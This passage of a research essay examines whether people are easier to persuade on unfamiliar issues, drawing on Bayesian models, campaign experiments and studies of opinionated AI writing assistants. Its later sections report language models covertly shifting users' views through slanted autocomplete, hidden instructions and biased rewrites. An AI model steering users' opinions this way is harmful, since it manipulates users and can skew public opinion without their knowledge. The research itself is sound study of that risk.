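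According to the theory that people follow party cues, a party supporter has no cue to follow on an unfamiliar issue until someone tells her where her party stands. If a chatbot mentions that her party supports the Lacey Act, she may switch from "don't know" to agreement at once. The theory predicts little change in her opinion if the chatbot gives only arguments.

### How far should a message move someone?

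Unlike these theories, a Bayesian model predicts how many points an opinion will shift. It treats an opinion as an estimate that people revise when they receive evidence. *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs* (Bullock, 2007) describes the version political scientists use most. It represents a person's prior, their opinion before the message, as a bell curve centred on their position, with a variance V that is large if the prior is vague and small if it is firm. The message also has a position and a variance M, which is small if it comes clearly and directly from a credible source and large if it is closer to a rumour.

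The person's new position is an average of the prior and the message, each weighted by one divided by its variance:

$$\text{new position} = \frac{\text{prior}/V + \text{message}/M}{1/V + 1/M}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by V × M and then subtracting the prior position gives the shift:

$$\text{shift} = (\text{message} - \text{prior}) \times \frac{V}{V + M}$$

The first factor is the distance between the person's opinion and the message's position. The second is the fraction of that distance the opinion moves, which is larger when the prior is vaguer. Suppose the message is at 80 on the 0-to-100 scale and M is 400.

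| Prior | Position before | V | Distance to message | Fraction travelled | Shift | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, in the middle | 50 | 400 | 30 | 1/2 | 15.0 | 65.0 |
| Firm, in the middle | 50 | 25 | 30 | 1/17 | 1.8 | 51.8 |
| Moderately firm, opposed | 10 | 200 | 70 | 1/3 | 23.3 | 33.3 |

The two people in the middle start equally far from the message, but the one with the vague prior moves more than eight times as far as the other. The opponent moves further still, even though his prior is firmer than hers, because he starts 70 points from the message and she starts 30 points from it. Any opponent who starts at 10 with a prior variance above about 109 moves further than she does.

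A variance of 400 may be too small for someone with no opinion at all. If she thought every position from 0 to 100 equally likely, her variance would be about 833 and she would move roughly 20 points, still less than the opponent. The 20-point figure is approximate because such a prior is not a bell curve. She would approach the full 30 points only as her variance grew without limit.

The opponent moved 23.3 points but still opposes the proposal, while the woman with the vague prior moved 15 points, from the middle to supporting it. Her smaller shift could matter more in a referendum.

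### Resistance and suspicion

The same formula led to a dispute about how to recognise biased learning. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, argued that unbiased people who begin with similar amounts of information should move by about the same amount, whatever their party. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, replied that the model does not easily produce this result. If priors are equally firm, people further from the evidence move further and opinions converge. With V at 200 for both, the opponent at 10 moves 23.3 points and someone at 50 moves 10. People would move by about the same amount only if the evidence lay far outside the range of everyone's prior views.

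If an experiment finds that opponents and undecided people move equally far, by Bartels's argument the opponents may have resisted the message. They could also have held their prior views more firmly or found the source less credible. The average shifts alone do not distinguish these explanations.

Real people seem to update somewhat less than the model implies. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill 2017) found that people learning political facts moved about 73 per cent as far as Bayes' rule predicts. When the information agreed with their prior beliefs, their learning was statistically indistinguishable from Bayes' rule, so most of the shortfall presumably came from information that contradicted them. If the opponent in the example moved less than 64 per cent of his predicted distance, he would move less than the woman with the vague prior. Hill studied beliefs about facts, and people may be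 more stubborn about policies.

Bullock points out that the standard model also assumes an unbiased source. People who suspect a slant should correct for it before updating their opinions. If both people treated the message at 80 as though it were at 65, the woman's shift would halve to 7.5 points and the opponent's would fall only to 18.3. But someone who has never heard of an issue may be less able to notice a slant than someone who knows the usual arguments, which would make her easier to move.

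The model is also limited because it implies that people always become more certain after hearing a message, even a surprising one, and that disagreement always shrinks. Bullock shows that other Bayesian models avoid these implications, but this flexibility makes the Bayesian approach harder to test.

### Why people without a view might move less

In the example, M was the same for everyone. If the woman with the vague prior only skims the chatbot's replies, raising her M to 1,600, her shift drops from 15 points to 6. Someone with a strong interest in the subject might read every line.

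She may also read the argument carefully and not understand it. For example, the complaint that the Lacey Act burdens small instrument makers with paperwork means little to someone who does not know that guitars can contain protected wood. In Zaller's terms, she has been exposed to the message but has not received it. This problem may be smaller in a conversation with a chatbot than with a fixed text, because she can ask the chatbot to explain, but she first has to realise that she is missing something.

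Even if she pays full attention and understands the arguments, her opinion may shift less because it started closer to the position they support. Experiments can separate this explanation from poor attention and poor understanding by comparing people who start with the same opinion. Any difference caused only by starting position should then disappear, while poor attention or understanding would still reduce the shift. Reading times and a short test on the arguments would help distinguish those two.

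The theories therefore disagree about both the size of the shift on an unfamiliar issue and what should become of it.

| Theory | Shift on an unfamiliar issue, compared with a familiar one | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Receive-accept-sample | Larger if people receive the message, since little else comes to mind | Fades as other considerations become easier to recall |
| Online processing | Larger if the evaluation is an average; the same if it is a sum | Can outlast memory of the arguments |
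| Elaboration likelihood | Larger or smaller, depending on the arguments and cues | Lasts longer if people thought carefully |
| Attitude strength | Usually larger, since people have less knowledge and certainty to resist with | Easy to reverse while the new attitude is weak |
| Party cues | Large if people learn their party's position, small if they hear only arguments | May have little effect on votes |
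| Bayesian updating | Larger from the same starting position, but often smaller than an opponent's shift | Stays until new evidence arrives |

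## Persuasion experiments before language models

Election campaigns try to persuade people about presidents, whom nearly everyone has an opinion on, and about ballot measures, which voters decide directly but few have read. Experiments on campaign leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits are therefore an early test of whether people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar subjects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, gathered 40 such experiments and ran nine more. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on votes was close to zero. Effects were larger on ballot measures, and apparently also in primaries, where voters choose a party's candidate, and many months before election day. Voters had probably heard less in these settings than they would by the end of a general election campaign, but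 the settings also differ in other ways.

### Arguments people have already heard

Suppose an argument raises support by 10 points among people who have never heard it and has no effect on people who have. The average effect in an experiment will be 7 points if 30 per cent of the participants have already heard the argument, but only 1 point if 90 per cent have. Pretreatment can therefore produce a small effect on a famous issue even if nobody resists the message.

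Kalla and Broockman make a similar argument about general elections. By election day, voters have had weeks of news coverage and have probably retained what interested them. Many still know little about the candidates, but a voter who has ignored a fact each time it came up in the news is unlikely to absorb it from a leaflet. Her ignorance comes from a lack of interest, so it doesn't make her easy to persuade. Someone who has never heard of the Lacey Act is in a different position, because the news rarely mentions it.

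Whether a message contains new facts also seems to matter. Campaigns often use frames, which present an issue so that one consideration stands out. An advocate might frame the Lacey Act as protection for rare animals, and an opponent might frame it as paperwork for small businesses. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2015 study in which Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus found that new information about the substance of a choice could change people's attitudes, and that frames had little effect once people had that information. Knowing more made these people harder to persuade, whatever their education or temperament.

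A survey experiment ensures that people see the message, whereas in ordinary life they may miss it. Barabas and Jerit's *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* compared what people learned about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in a survey experiment and from real news coverage. Outside the experiment, only two groups learned roughly as much as its participants did: people whose preferred news source had carried the facts, and people who had been uncertain about the facts from the start. The second group's learning fits the idea that weak priors are easier to change. However, factual questions about Medicare have right answers, and people can learn them without changing their opinion of the programme.

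### When the other side replies

In a real dispute, people usually hear from both sides. Kalla and Broockman cite 2004 work by the political scientist James Druckman, which found that hearing both sides limits and often eliminates the effect of frames. Zaller's formula may explain why. For someone with one consideration on each side, a new liberal argument raises the chance of a liberal answer from 50 per cent to 67, and a conservative reply brings it back to 50. For someone with ten on each side, the chance rises to only 52 per cent before returning to 50. An experimenter who measured opinion between the two messages would find a shift of 17 points in the first person and 2 in the second.

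A reply may cancel the first message less completely if it comes later. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman ran an experiment over time to find out when and how often one side should answer the other's frame. People who were motivated to form strong opinions when they met the first frame tended to defend those opinions against later frames, so the best time to reply depended on the audience.

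This gives an advantage to whoever explains an issue first, at least when the audience is motivated to form an opinion. Once someone has formed an attitude towards the Lacey Act, the next advocate may have to argue against it. Someone who reads the first message without forming much of an opinion would presumably have less to defend. Both people might report the same shift immediately after the first message, so researchers who measured attitudes only then could not tell which of them would resist an opposing message.

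### The last weeks of a general election

For their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Kalla and Broockman looked for every public study that could credibly estimate how campaign contact affects which candidate voters choose. Most were randomised trials. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, canvassers, leaflets, and television and online advertisements. Where they could, the researchers estimated the effect on people the campaign reached. If canvassers speak to half of the people on their list, and support across the whole list is 2 points higher than in the control group, the effect on those they reached is 4 points. This makes different kinds of contact easier to compare, but it magnifies chance differences when the campaign reaches only a small share of its list.

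Within two months of a general election, contact from a campaign raised its share of the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). At that average, a campaign would persuade about one in 800 of the voters it reached, and at the top of the interval about one in 175. Only two of the 29 estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero, and in one of those the candidate had knocked on doors in person. Kalla and Broockman also learned of at least five other experiments that had found no effect and had not been written up, so the published studies may slightly overstate the average.

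The result was similar at every level of government. This counts against the simple idea that people are easy to persuade about things they know little about, because voters presumably know much less about a candidate for the state legislature than about a candidate for president. Kalla and Broockman attribute the lack of an effect partly to party labels. A voter who has heard of neither candidate can still tell which is the Democrat, and she may feel strongly enough about the parties to decide her vote on that basis.

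Another possibility was that voters never took in the messages, since people often throw leaflets away unread. The eight existing estimates for personal contact close to an election were imprecise, averaging −2 points with a standard error of 1.7. The two researchers therefore worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, on nine studies in 2015 and 2016. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. These studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

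Canvassers who talk to voters on their doorsteps can be confident that the voters heard the message, though not that they understood or remembered it. Poor canvassing does not seem to explain the result either, because the same organisation had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary and a 2015 special election. Rival canvassers had not tired the voters out, since the vast majority had received no other persuasive visit at the door.

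### Early in a campaign

If familiarity makes voters harder to persuade, the same kind of message should work better early in a campaign. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the effect immediately, the average effect was 2.13 points. Kalla and Broockman call this clearly positive, although the confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 4.45. They point out that one study, with seven imprecise estimates, differs from the rest. Without it, the average is 3.16 points (confidence interval 1.34 to 4.99).

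Two of the experiments in the meta-analysis measured the effect of early contact twice, and also included contact closer to the election:

| Form of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact within two months of the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | 5.44 points | −0.17 | 1.22 |
| Mail | 3.04 points | −0.66 | 1.07 |

These comparisons are better than comparing a famous issue with an obscure one, because the kind of election and the form of contact stay the same while voters become better informed. But the intervals around the figures in the last column are wide, from −2.29 to 4.72 for television and from −2.81 to 4.95 for mail. Neither experiment shows on its own that late contact works less well, so the evidence for this is the pattern across studies.

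As voters become more familiar with their options during those months, they also hear arguments from both sides in the news and bring their choice into line with their party and other loyalties. Kalla and Broockman think that early contact works by making some considerations temporarily stand out, and that its effect fades when competing messages arrive. On this account, voters are easier to persuade in spring partly because nobody has yet reminded them of their loyalties.

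An effect can also disappear for two different reasons. Suppose that in June 55 per cent of the voters whom a campaign contacted support its candidate, compared with 50 per cent of the control group, but by November the difference is zero. The contacted voters may have forgotten the message, leaving both groups at 50 per cent. Or the control group may have learned the same thing from the news, leaving both at 55 per cent. In the second case, the June message persuaded people and they stayed persuaded, but the campaign gained nothing by delivering it early.

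### Ballot measures and primaries

Ballot measures and primaries give voters no party label to guide their choice. Campaign contact had an average effect of 3.23 points on ballot measures (interval 1.44 to 5.03) and 4.51 points in primaries (interval −1.40 to 10.42). The interval excludes zero for ballot measures but not for primaries, although Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in both settings as clear and significant. The primary average comes from only seven estimates, which range from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42.3 points for visits by a candidate. The estimate for candidate visits has an interval from about 5 to 80.

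Voters often know little about the details of a ballot measure, so the larger average looks like evidence that unfamiliarity helps persuasion. The estimates for individual measures do not fall into that pattern, as a few of them show:

| Subject of the measure | Form of contact | Effect in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood for fetuses | Phone and canvassing | 6.30 | 0.42 to 12.18 |
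| Affirmative action | Phone and canvassing | 4.20 | 1.55 to 6.85 |
| Crime | Mail | 2.20 | 1.02 to 3.38 |
| School board | Mail | 0.40 | −0.78 to 1.58 |
| Redistricting | Mail | −0.25 | −1.23 to 0.73 |

Campaigns changed votes on abortion and affirmative action, even though Americans had argued about both for decades. Mailed leaflets about redistricting, the redrawing of electoral boundaries, had no detectable effect, although presumably few people had firm views about it. The form of contact probably explains some of the difference, since a conversation may persuade people better than a leaflet. But leaflets about crime also did better than those about redistricting, and surely more people already had views on crime.

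One explanation is that existing attitudes towards the wider subject can make a message about an unfamiliar proposal more effective. A voter who has worried about crime for years can apply that attitude as soon as a leaflet tells her what a proposal would do, much like the opponent of poaching who learns what the Lacey Act bans. A voter with no feelings about electoral boundaries learns just as much from a leaflet about redistricting, but has no existing attitude to apply. The table contains too few estimates, and the campaigns differ too much, to establish this explanation.

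To explain the gap between ballot measures and general elections, Kalla and Broockman emphasise the missing party label on ballot measures. They point out that nearly all the primaries and ballot measures in their data were competitive, so fierce competition alone cannot explain why campaigns had no effect in general elections. But voters usually also know little about the proposal on a ballot measure, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the missing label from the effect of knowing little.

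### Telling voters something new about a candidate

The same two researchers later tested more directly whether a campaign's persuasive effect depends on how much voters already know. Broockman and Kalla (2023), *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, gives two possible explanations for why these effects are small. Voters may stay loyal to their party whatever they hear, or campaigns may tell them little that they don't already know. The second is roughly the Bayesian explanation, in which a message moves people less when their prior is firm.

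The podcast *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (Grossmann and Kalla, 2022) describes four survey experiments conducted during the 2020 presidential election, with 113,742 people and 291 messages. People were easier to persuade with information about the candidate they knew less about, and messages with more information had larger effects. Some people even abandoned their own party's candidate, so party loyalty did not make them immune to what they read. Specific information about Joe Biden, who was challenging President Donald Trump, was especially persuasive.

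This design compares messages about two candidates in the same election, so differences in education or political interest between well-informed and uninformed people cannot explain the gap. The messages may have differed in quality, but with 291 of them, a few unusually good ones about Biden are less likely to have produced the result.

After almost four years of Trump's presidency, most voters had firm attitudes towards him and had heard the main arguments about him. Either could explain why messages about him had a smaller effect, and it is hard to tell which does. Biden had been vice-president for eight years, so many of the people whose votes changed must have had some opinion of him. The experiments therefore show that people respond to new information about someone they know less well, but not that a message works only on people with no existing attitude.

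Voters can be unaware of basic facts even about a presidential candidate. Slow Boring's *What's better than calling Trump weird?* describes a survey from the 2024 campaign in which half of swing-state voters did not know that Kamala Harris opposed cutting Social Security benefits, and a third did not know that she wanted to raise taxes on the rich and on corporations. Telling voters such facts could persuade them if they would care about the facts once they heard them, but is much less likely to if they had already seen the facts in the news and ignored them, as Kalla and Broockman suppose most had by the end of a campaign. Survey experiments tend to favour the conclusion that voters would care, because participants answer right after seeing the fact.

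Advertising tests also allow a comparison between well-known and less-known candidates. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues analysed all the tests that American campaigns ran on the research platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020, so campaigns could not have hidden their failures. The archive contains 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. In 2020, the average advertisement moved vote choice by about 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in races for lower offices. The information account predicts this larger effect for lesser-known candidates. But the average for lower offices was 2.3 points in 2018, so the difference between the two years was larger than the difference between the two levels of office.

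### Supporters and opponents

Campaign experiments give little sign that messages move their natural opponents less than everyone else, as they should if firm views make people resist. Kalla and Broockman found no clear evidence that particular groups of voters were reliably easier to persuade, and campaign contact did not work mainly by winning back a party's own supporters. Researchers who tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign also found small effects that hardly differed between the parties' supporters. A message that helps one side seems to shift people on both sides slightly in the same direction.

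This is good evidence against the idea that opponents usually harden their position when they meet an argument they dislike. It is weaker evidence about people without an attitude. Party membership indicates which way someone leans, but not how strong their prior is. A committed Democrat and a committed Republican may both have firm views of a famous candidate, so even if the two move equally far, we can't infer how far either would have moved on a subject new to them.

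Small effects also make differences between groups hard to detect. If an experimenter splits her participants into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. Suppose an advertisement moves people by an average of 1 point, with a standard error of 0.4. If people with weak views moved by 1.5 points, three times as much as the 0.5 points for people with firm views, the difference would be 1 point with a standard error of 0.8, and the experimenter would most likely report that she had found no difference.

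Campaigns can sometimes find persuadable voters by running experiments, but not by looking for people who know little about politics. Kalla and Broockman report that Working America ran large experiments early in the 2016 cycle to see which groups of voters responded, then concentrated on those groups. The strategy appears to have worked in some states, but the responsive groups were hard to predict and differed from one election to another. Working America would not have needed the experiments if political ignorance reliably identified persuadable voters.

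### New information or no attitude

People who have no attitude toward something usually also lack information about it, but either can occur without the other. A voter may have no opinion on a school-board measure even after seeing the case for it on three leaflets. In the Bayesian model, a fourth leaflet making the same case carries no new evidence, so it should not move her, however vague her prior. Someone who has admired a senator for twenty years may never have heard how he voted on a bill she cares about. Learning how he voted should move her at least a little, even if her prior is firm.

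Apart from visits by a candidate, only one estimate in Kalla and Broockman's meta-analysis from close to a general election was distinguishable from zero. It came from a mail campaign that had first surveyed individual voters to find those it might persuade, and the effect was 3.90 points, with an interval from 1.16 to 6.64. According to Kalla and Broockman, campaigns can succeed this way when the opposing candidate has taken an unusually unpopular position and they can find voters torn between that position and their party. These voters already had a party and an opinion on the issue, but apparently had not known that their party's candidate disagreed with them.

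New information is therefore the better-supported explanation for the larger campaign effects, since it accounts for movement among people who already had attitudes. It also explains why messages with more informational content worked better in 2020. Lacking an attitude may separately increase the effects, as the results for people who were uncertain about Medicare suggest, but none of these experiments varied whether people had an attitude while keeping the novelty of the message fixed. That would require giving equally new facts to people with and without a prior view of the same subject, and comparing those who started at the same point on the scale. Experiments on obscure laws usually cannot do this, because nearly all their participants lack an attitude and nearly everything they read is new to them.

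## Experiments on writing with an opinionated language model

Voters in the campaign experiments read or heard messages that somebody else had written, whereas people who use an autocomplete tool write much of the message themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a tool changes what people think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the researchers had set to praise social media for some participants and criticise it for others. The researchers chose the topic because it was easy to discuss and politically relevant, but not so controversial that entrenched views would interfere.

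### Suggestions for and against social media

When participants paused, a suggested continuation appeared about a second and a half later. They could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing. The software sent GPT-3 their text preceded by a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society (or bad, in the other group). When participants argued strongly for the opposite side, the suggestions followed their argument instead, so the researchers added another hidden instruction just before the latest sentence. Judges rated a sample of the suggestions and found that 86 per cent of the complete sentences took the intended side, compared with 62 per cent of the completions of sentences that participants had already begun.

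Five hundred judges rated the sentences in the finished posts. In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. Participants who saw suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the model's side, whichever side that was. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), the average post moved by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

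Convenience explains some of this. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the model. The fast writers may also have cared less about the issue, in which case the gap may reflect weaker attitudes. Or they may have been fast because they accepted suggestions.

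The shift also appeared in a later survey. Of the people who had seen favourable suggestions, 45 per cent said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for favourable suggestions and 0.19 for critical ones, each less than half the effect on the posts. Part of this difference may come from measurement, since an average over several sentences contains less random error than a single answer. The difference would also arise if some people wrote things they did not come to believe.

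Everyone in the experiment had heard of social media, but many may have been torn about it. Control participants tended to open with positive sentences and end with critical ones, and their survey answers split almost evenly between yes, no and undecided. Ambivalent people already know arguments for both sides, so a suggestion may influence them just by bringing one side to mind.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because they feared this would make people feel committed to their answers. They asked participants afterwards what they had thought before it. The suggestions had shifted these recollections too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation, so the recalled opinions are a poor guide to people's prior opinions and cannot show whether those with weak prior opinions moved further.

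### Tests, executions, felons' votes, crops and fracking

Several of the same researchers then studied other issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, and *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education while a later model, GPT-3.5, suggested text that favoured the tests. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 1,097 people to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas), and set GPT-4 to lean liberal or conservative depending on the topic. They had also measured participants' opinions weeks earlier,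 so they did not have to rely on recollections.

On standardised testing, people who wrote with the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group. In the second experiment, participants moved from their earlier opinions towards the model's position, while the control group did not shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports this shift on all the topics.

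Few participants noticed the model's slant. About three-quarters of those who saw the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the social media experiment, 10 per cent of participants who agreed with the model said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. People new to an issue may also miss a slant, since they hold no opposing view.

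### New arguments or self-persuasion?

To test whether the suggestions influenced people by giving them arguments they had not considered, Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed a third group in the first experiment a list of the model's arguments before they wrote their essays unaided. The list had less effect than the autocomplete tool. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), concludes that new information does not fully explain the suggestions' influence.

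The comparison is useful, but the conditions differ in more than whether people wrote the arguments down. People can skim a list and forget much of it before they start writing, whereas suggestions appear one at a time while they are writing and looking for something to say. The suggestions may therefore have worked better because people paid more attention to them.

Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that new arguments fully explain the model's influence. Participants' posts differed from those of the control group by a similar amount from the first sentence onwards, whereas they should have drifted towards the model's side if arguments had gradually convinced people. But a single early suggestion could produce the same pattern by bringing one side's arguments to mind.

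The other explanations involve self-persuasion, in which people change their own minds by putting a position into words. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author of the 2026 paper, told Dolan that the experiments could not determine which of three mechanisms was responsible:

- In cognitive dissonance, people adjust their attitude to fit what they have written.
- In self-perception, the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory, people infer what they think from what they have written, much as an observer would.
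- In biased scanning, writing for one side makes that side's arguments easier to recall when the survey question comes up. This is close to Zaller's account of how people answer surveys.

These mechanisms predict different effects on people without a prior opinion. Suppose a chatbot's suggestions lead two people to each write a post against the Lacey Act, one who has supported the act for years and one who has just heard of it. Dissonance should mainly affect the supporter, because the newcomer has no earlier attitude for the post to contradict. Self-perception should mainly affect the newcomer, because the supporter already knows his opinion and she has little besides the post from which to infer hers. Biased scanning should also affect her more, because she has few other arguments to recall. So if self-persuasion explains the shifts, weak priors could make people either more or less susceptible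 to the model's influence, depending on the mechanism.

About 30 per cent of the participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. They were probably not more favourable to the model's side to begin with, because participants in the social media experiment who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. A group that accepted none should therefore contain more opponents than the control group. The shift in their attitudes did not depend on accepting suggestions, but they may still have persuaded themselves by writing the suggested ideas in their own words.

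In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated model, then replayed each session and asked them what they had been thinking. Many said that suggestions appeared before they had worked out their own next point, and that they stopped composing to judge them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another realised while watching the replay that they had moved away from their initial neutral position, and was content with the change. The writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete the text.

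Most of the writers accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, or at least did not disagree. People new to the Lacey Act would have little basis for disagreeing with a plausible suggestion, so they might accept more. But writers also rejected suggestions that did not match their own experience, and hardly anyone has personal experience of the act.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the original experiment, sorting the text into 20 subjects such as mental health. People were much more likely to write about a subject if the suggestions had mentioned it, even after the analysis allowed for text they had accepted directly. The suggestions may not have caused this, because GPT-3 based them on what the person had already typed. Someone who begins a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness, and might have written more about it anyway.

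### Warnings and debriefing

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the AI tool's bias before they wrote, and debriefed others straight after. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in participants' opinions. Williams-Ceci said the team was surprised that the warning failed, because similar measures had worked against misinformation.

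In the Bayesian model, people who suspect a slant should discount the message and change their opinions less. Warnings do seem to have this effect elsewhere. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. In a visual sorting task described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a simulated AI system gave wrong advice on certain patterns. In the second phase, people who had been warned misclassified 15 per cent of those patterns, compared with 24 per cent among people who had not.

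Autocomplete may be different because it leaves people unsure what to discount. A chatbot's argument plainly comes from the chatbot, and a question about a pattern of light and dark squares has a right answer. But a writer who has approved every sentence of her essay regards it as her own opinion, so a warning about the tool may not seem to apply. This would also explain why the debriefing failed. On the self-perception account, learning about the tool's bias should make her less inclined to treat the essay as evidence of what she thinks, but only if she accepts that the tool shaped it. Most participants denied that it had influenced them.

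Mor Naaman, who worked on all these co-writing studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Doing so would protect people against suggestions that arrive before they have had an idea, but someone facing an unfamiliar issue may have no thoughts to write down.

### What the choice of topics reveals about priors

The topics range from the death penalty, which Americans have debated for generations, to genetically modified organisms, which most people have heard of but probably few have studied. None is nearly as obscure as the Lacey Act. Attitudes shifted on all of them, so co-writing can change people's stated views even on familiar issues.

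The second experiment does not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity on the size of the shift. Topics were assigned at random, so the people who wrote about fracking were similar to those who wrote about the death penalty. But the topics differed in the quality of the available arguments, how strongly the parties disagree and which way the model leaned, as well as in familiarity. With only four topics, any of these differences could explain why one shift was larger than another.

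The experiment was also small for this purpose, with about 270 participants per topic. Suppose half of them wrote with suggestions, and answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Even if the true effect was 0.6 points on fracking and only 0.3 on the death penalty, the researchers would probably not have been able to tell the two apart. (Using the earlier opinions would improve the precision somewhat.)

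Comparing individuals within a topic would avoid some of these problems, but the five-point scale grouped people who had never considered fracking with people who were torn about it, both under "not sure". People already at the model's end of the scale could not move any further toward its position.

Autocomplete creates another difficulty because people with firm views may see less persuasive suggestions. In the social media experiment, the suggestions supported the intended side less often when participants had begun the sentence themselves, and they tended to agree with participants who argued strongly. Someone who starts typing an attack on social media may therefore see fewer arguments in its favour than someone who has typed nothing. If the first person's opinion then changes less, she may have resisted the arguments or simply read fewer of them. A fair test would show both people the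 same suggestions, whatever they typed.

### When the model rewrites the whole post

A writing tool can also alter the view a person publishes without changing her mind. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026, Oxford Internet Institute and Hasso Plattner Institute) tested nine language models on human-written posts and arguments about contested topics. The researchers told the models to improve or draft a post while preserving the meaning of the original. Five classifiers, programs trained on texts already labelled as for or against, then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

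The models changed the scores in consistent directions. Gemma, a model from Google, made posts more favourable towards every topic in the main analysis, including abortion and feminism, except atheism. The other models had broadly similar effects, although some of their shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers excluded rewrites that switched sides because a user would be unlikely to publish them.

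Clearer wording cannot easily explain this, because it should make favourable posts look more favourable and hostile posts more hostile, and these effects would largely cancel out in a sample with equal numbers of each. But politeness might explain some of it. If a model removes insults from a post against feminism, the post could score as less hostile even if its argument stays the same.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used human readers instead of classifiers to judge writers' opinions. The 1,501 British writers each gave opinions on three of 100 political proposals, wrote a paragraph on each, and then received an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 per cent of these versions, and preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63 per cent of the time. Readers who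 did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought that the AI-assisted writers held more extreme views, by 4.5 points out of 100, and were more confident, by 7.8 points. In an evenly divided public, a push towards the extremes would leave the average opinion roughly unchanged, unlike the push towards one side that Tsirtsis and colleagues found.

Weakly held opinions may change most when people write with AI. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence with AI, while those who had already seemed confident gained about 3. Some of this gap is regression to the mean, because only about ten people rated each paragraph, and writers who scored low partly by chance would tend to score higher the next time anyway. Distortion was also larger when the model received only a numerical rating of the proposal than when it received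 a full paragraph to rewrite. Someone new to an issue might have a rating in mind but no reasons for it, which leaves the model to supply them. The main results did not depend on ignorance of the proposal, since they held when the researchers excluded people who said they knew little about it. The study measured how readers saw the writers and did not test whether the writers' own attitudes changed.

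A short instruction that users would not normally read can also determine which side a tool favours, as the hidden line did in the social media experiment. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and applied it to 78 posts about abortion. Grok's statements supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts favouring abortion rights, and only 4 per cent of its statements about anti-abortion posts contradicted them. When the researchers removed a guideline asking for answers "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

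Everything that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured was text. Their claim about public opinion comes from a simulation, in which each person repeatedly averages her original opinion with the opinions she sees in other people's posts:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(0)$ is person i's original opinion and $\lambda_i$ is her stubbornness, the weight she gives it. $W_{ij}$ is the influence of person j on her, and $y_j$ is j's opinion as it appears after AI editing. In the simplest version, everyone uses the tool, is equally stubborn and belongs to a network in which influence balances out. Editing keeps a fraction m of each opinion's distance from a fixed point that the model favours. The average opinion then ends up shifting by

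$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

times the shift that editing would cause once, without any social influence. Suppose m is 0.9 and a single round of editing moves the average by 2 points out of 100. With stubbornness at 0.3, the final shift is 3.8 points. At 0.1 it is 9.5 points, and at 0.6 it is only about 1.3, less than the original nudge. Simulations on real network structures, with editing patterns estimated from Gemma's rewrites, produced final shifts of up to 8.9 times the one-off effect.

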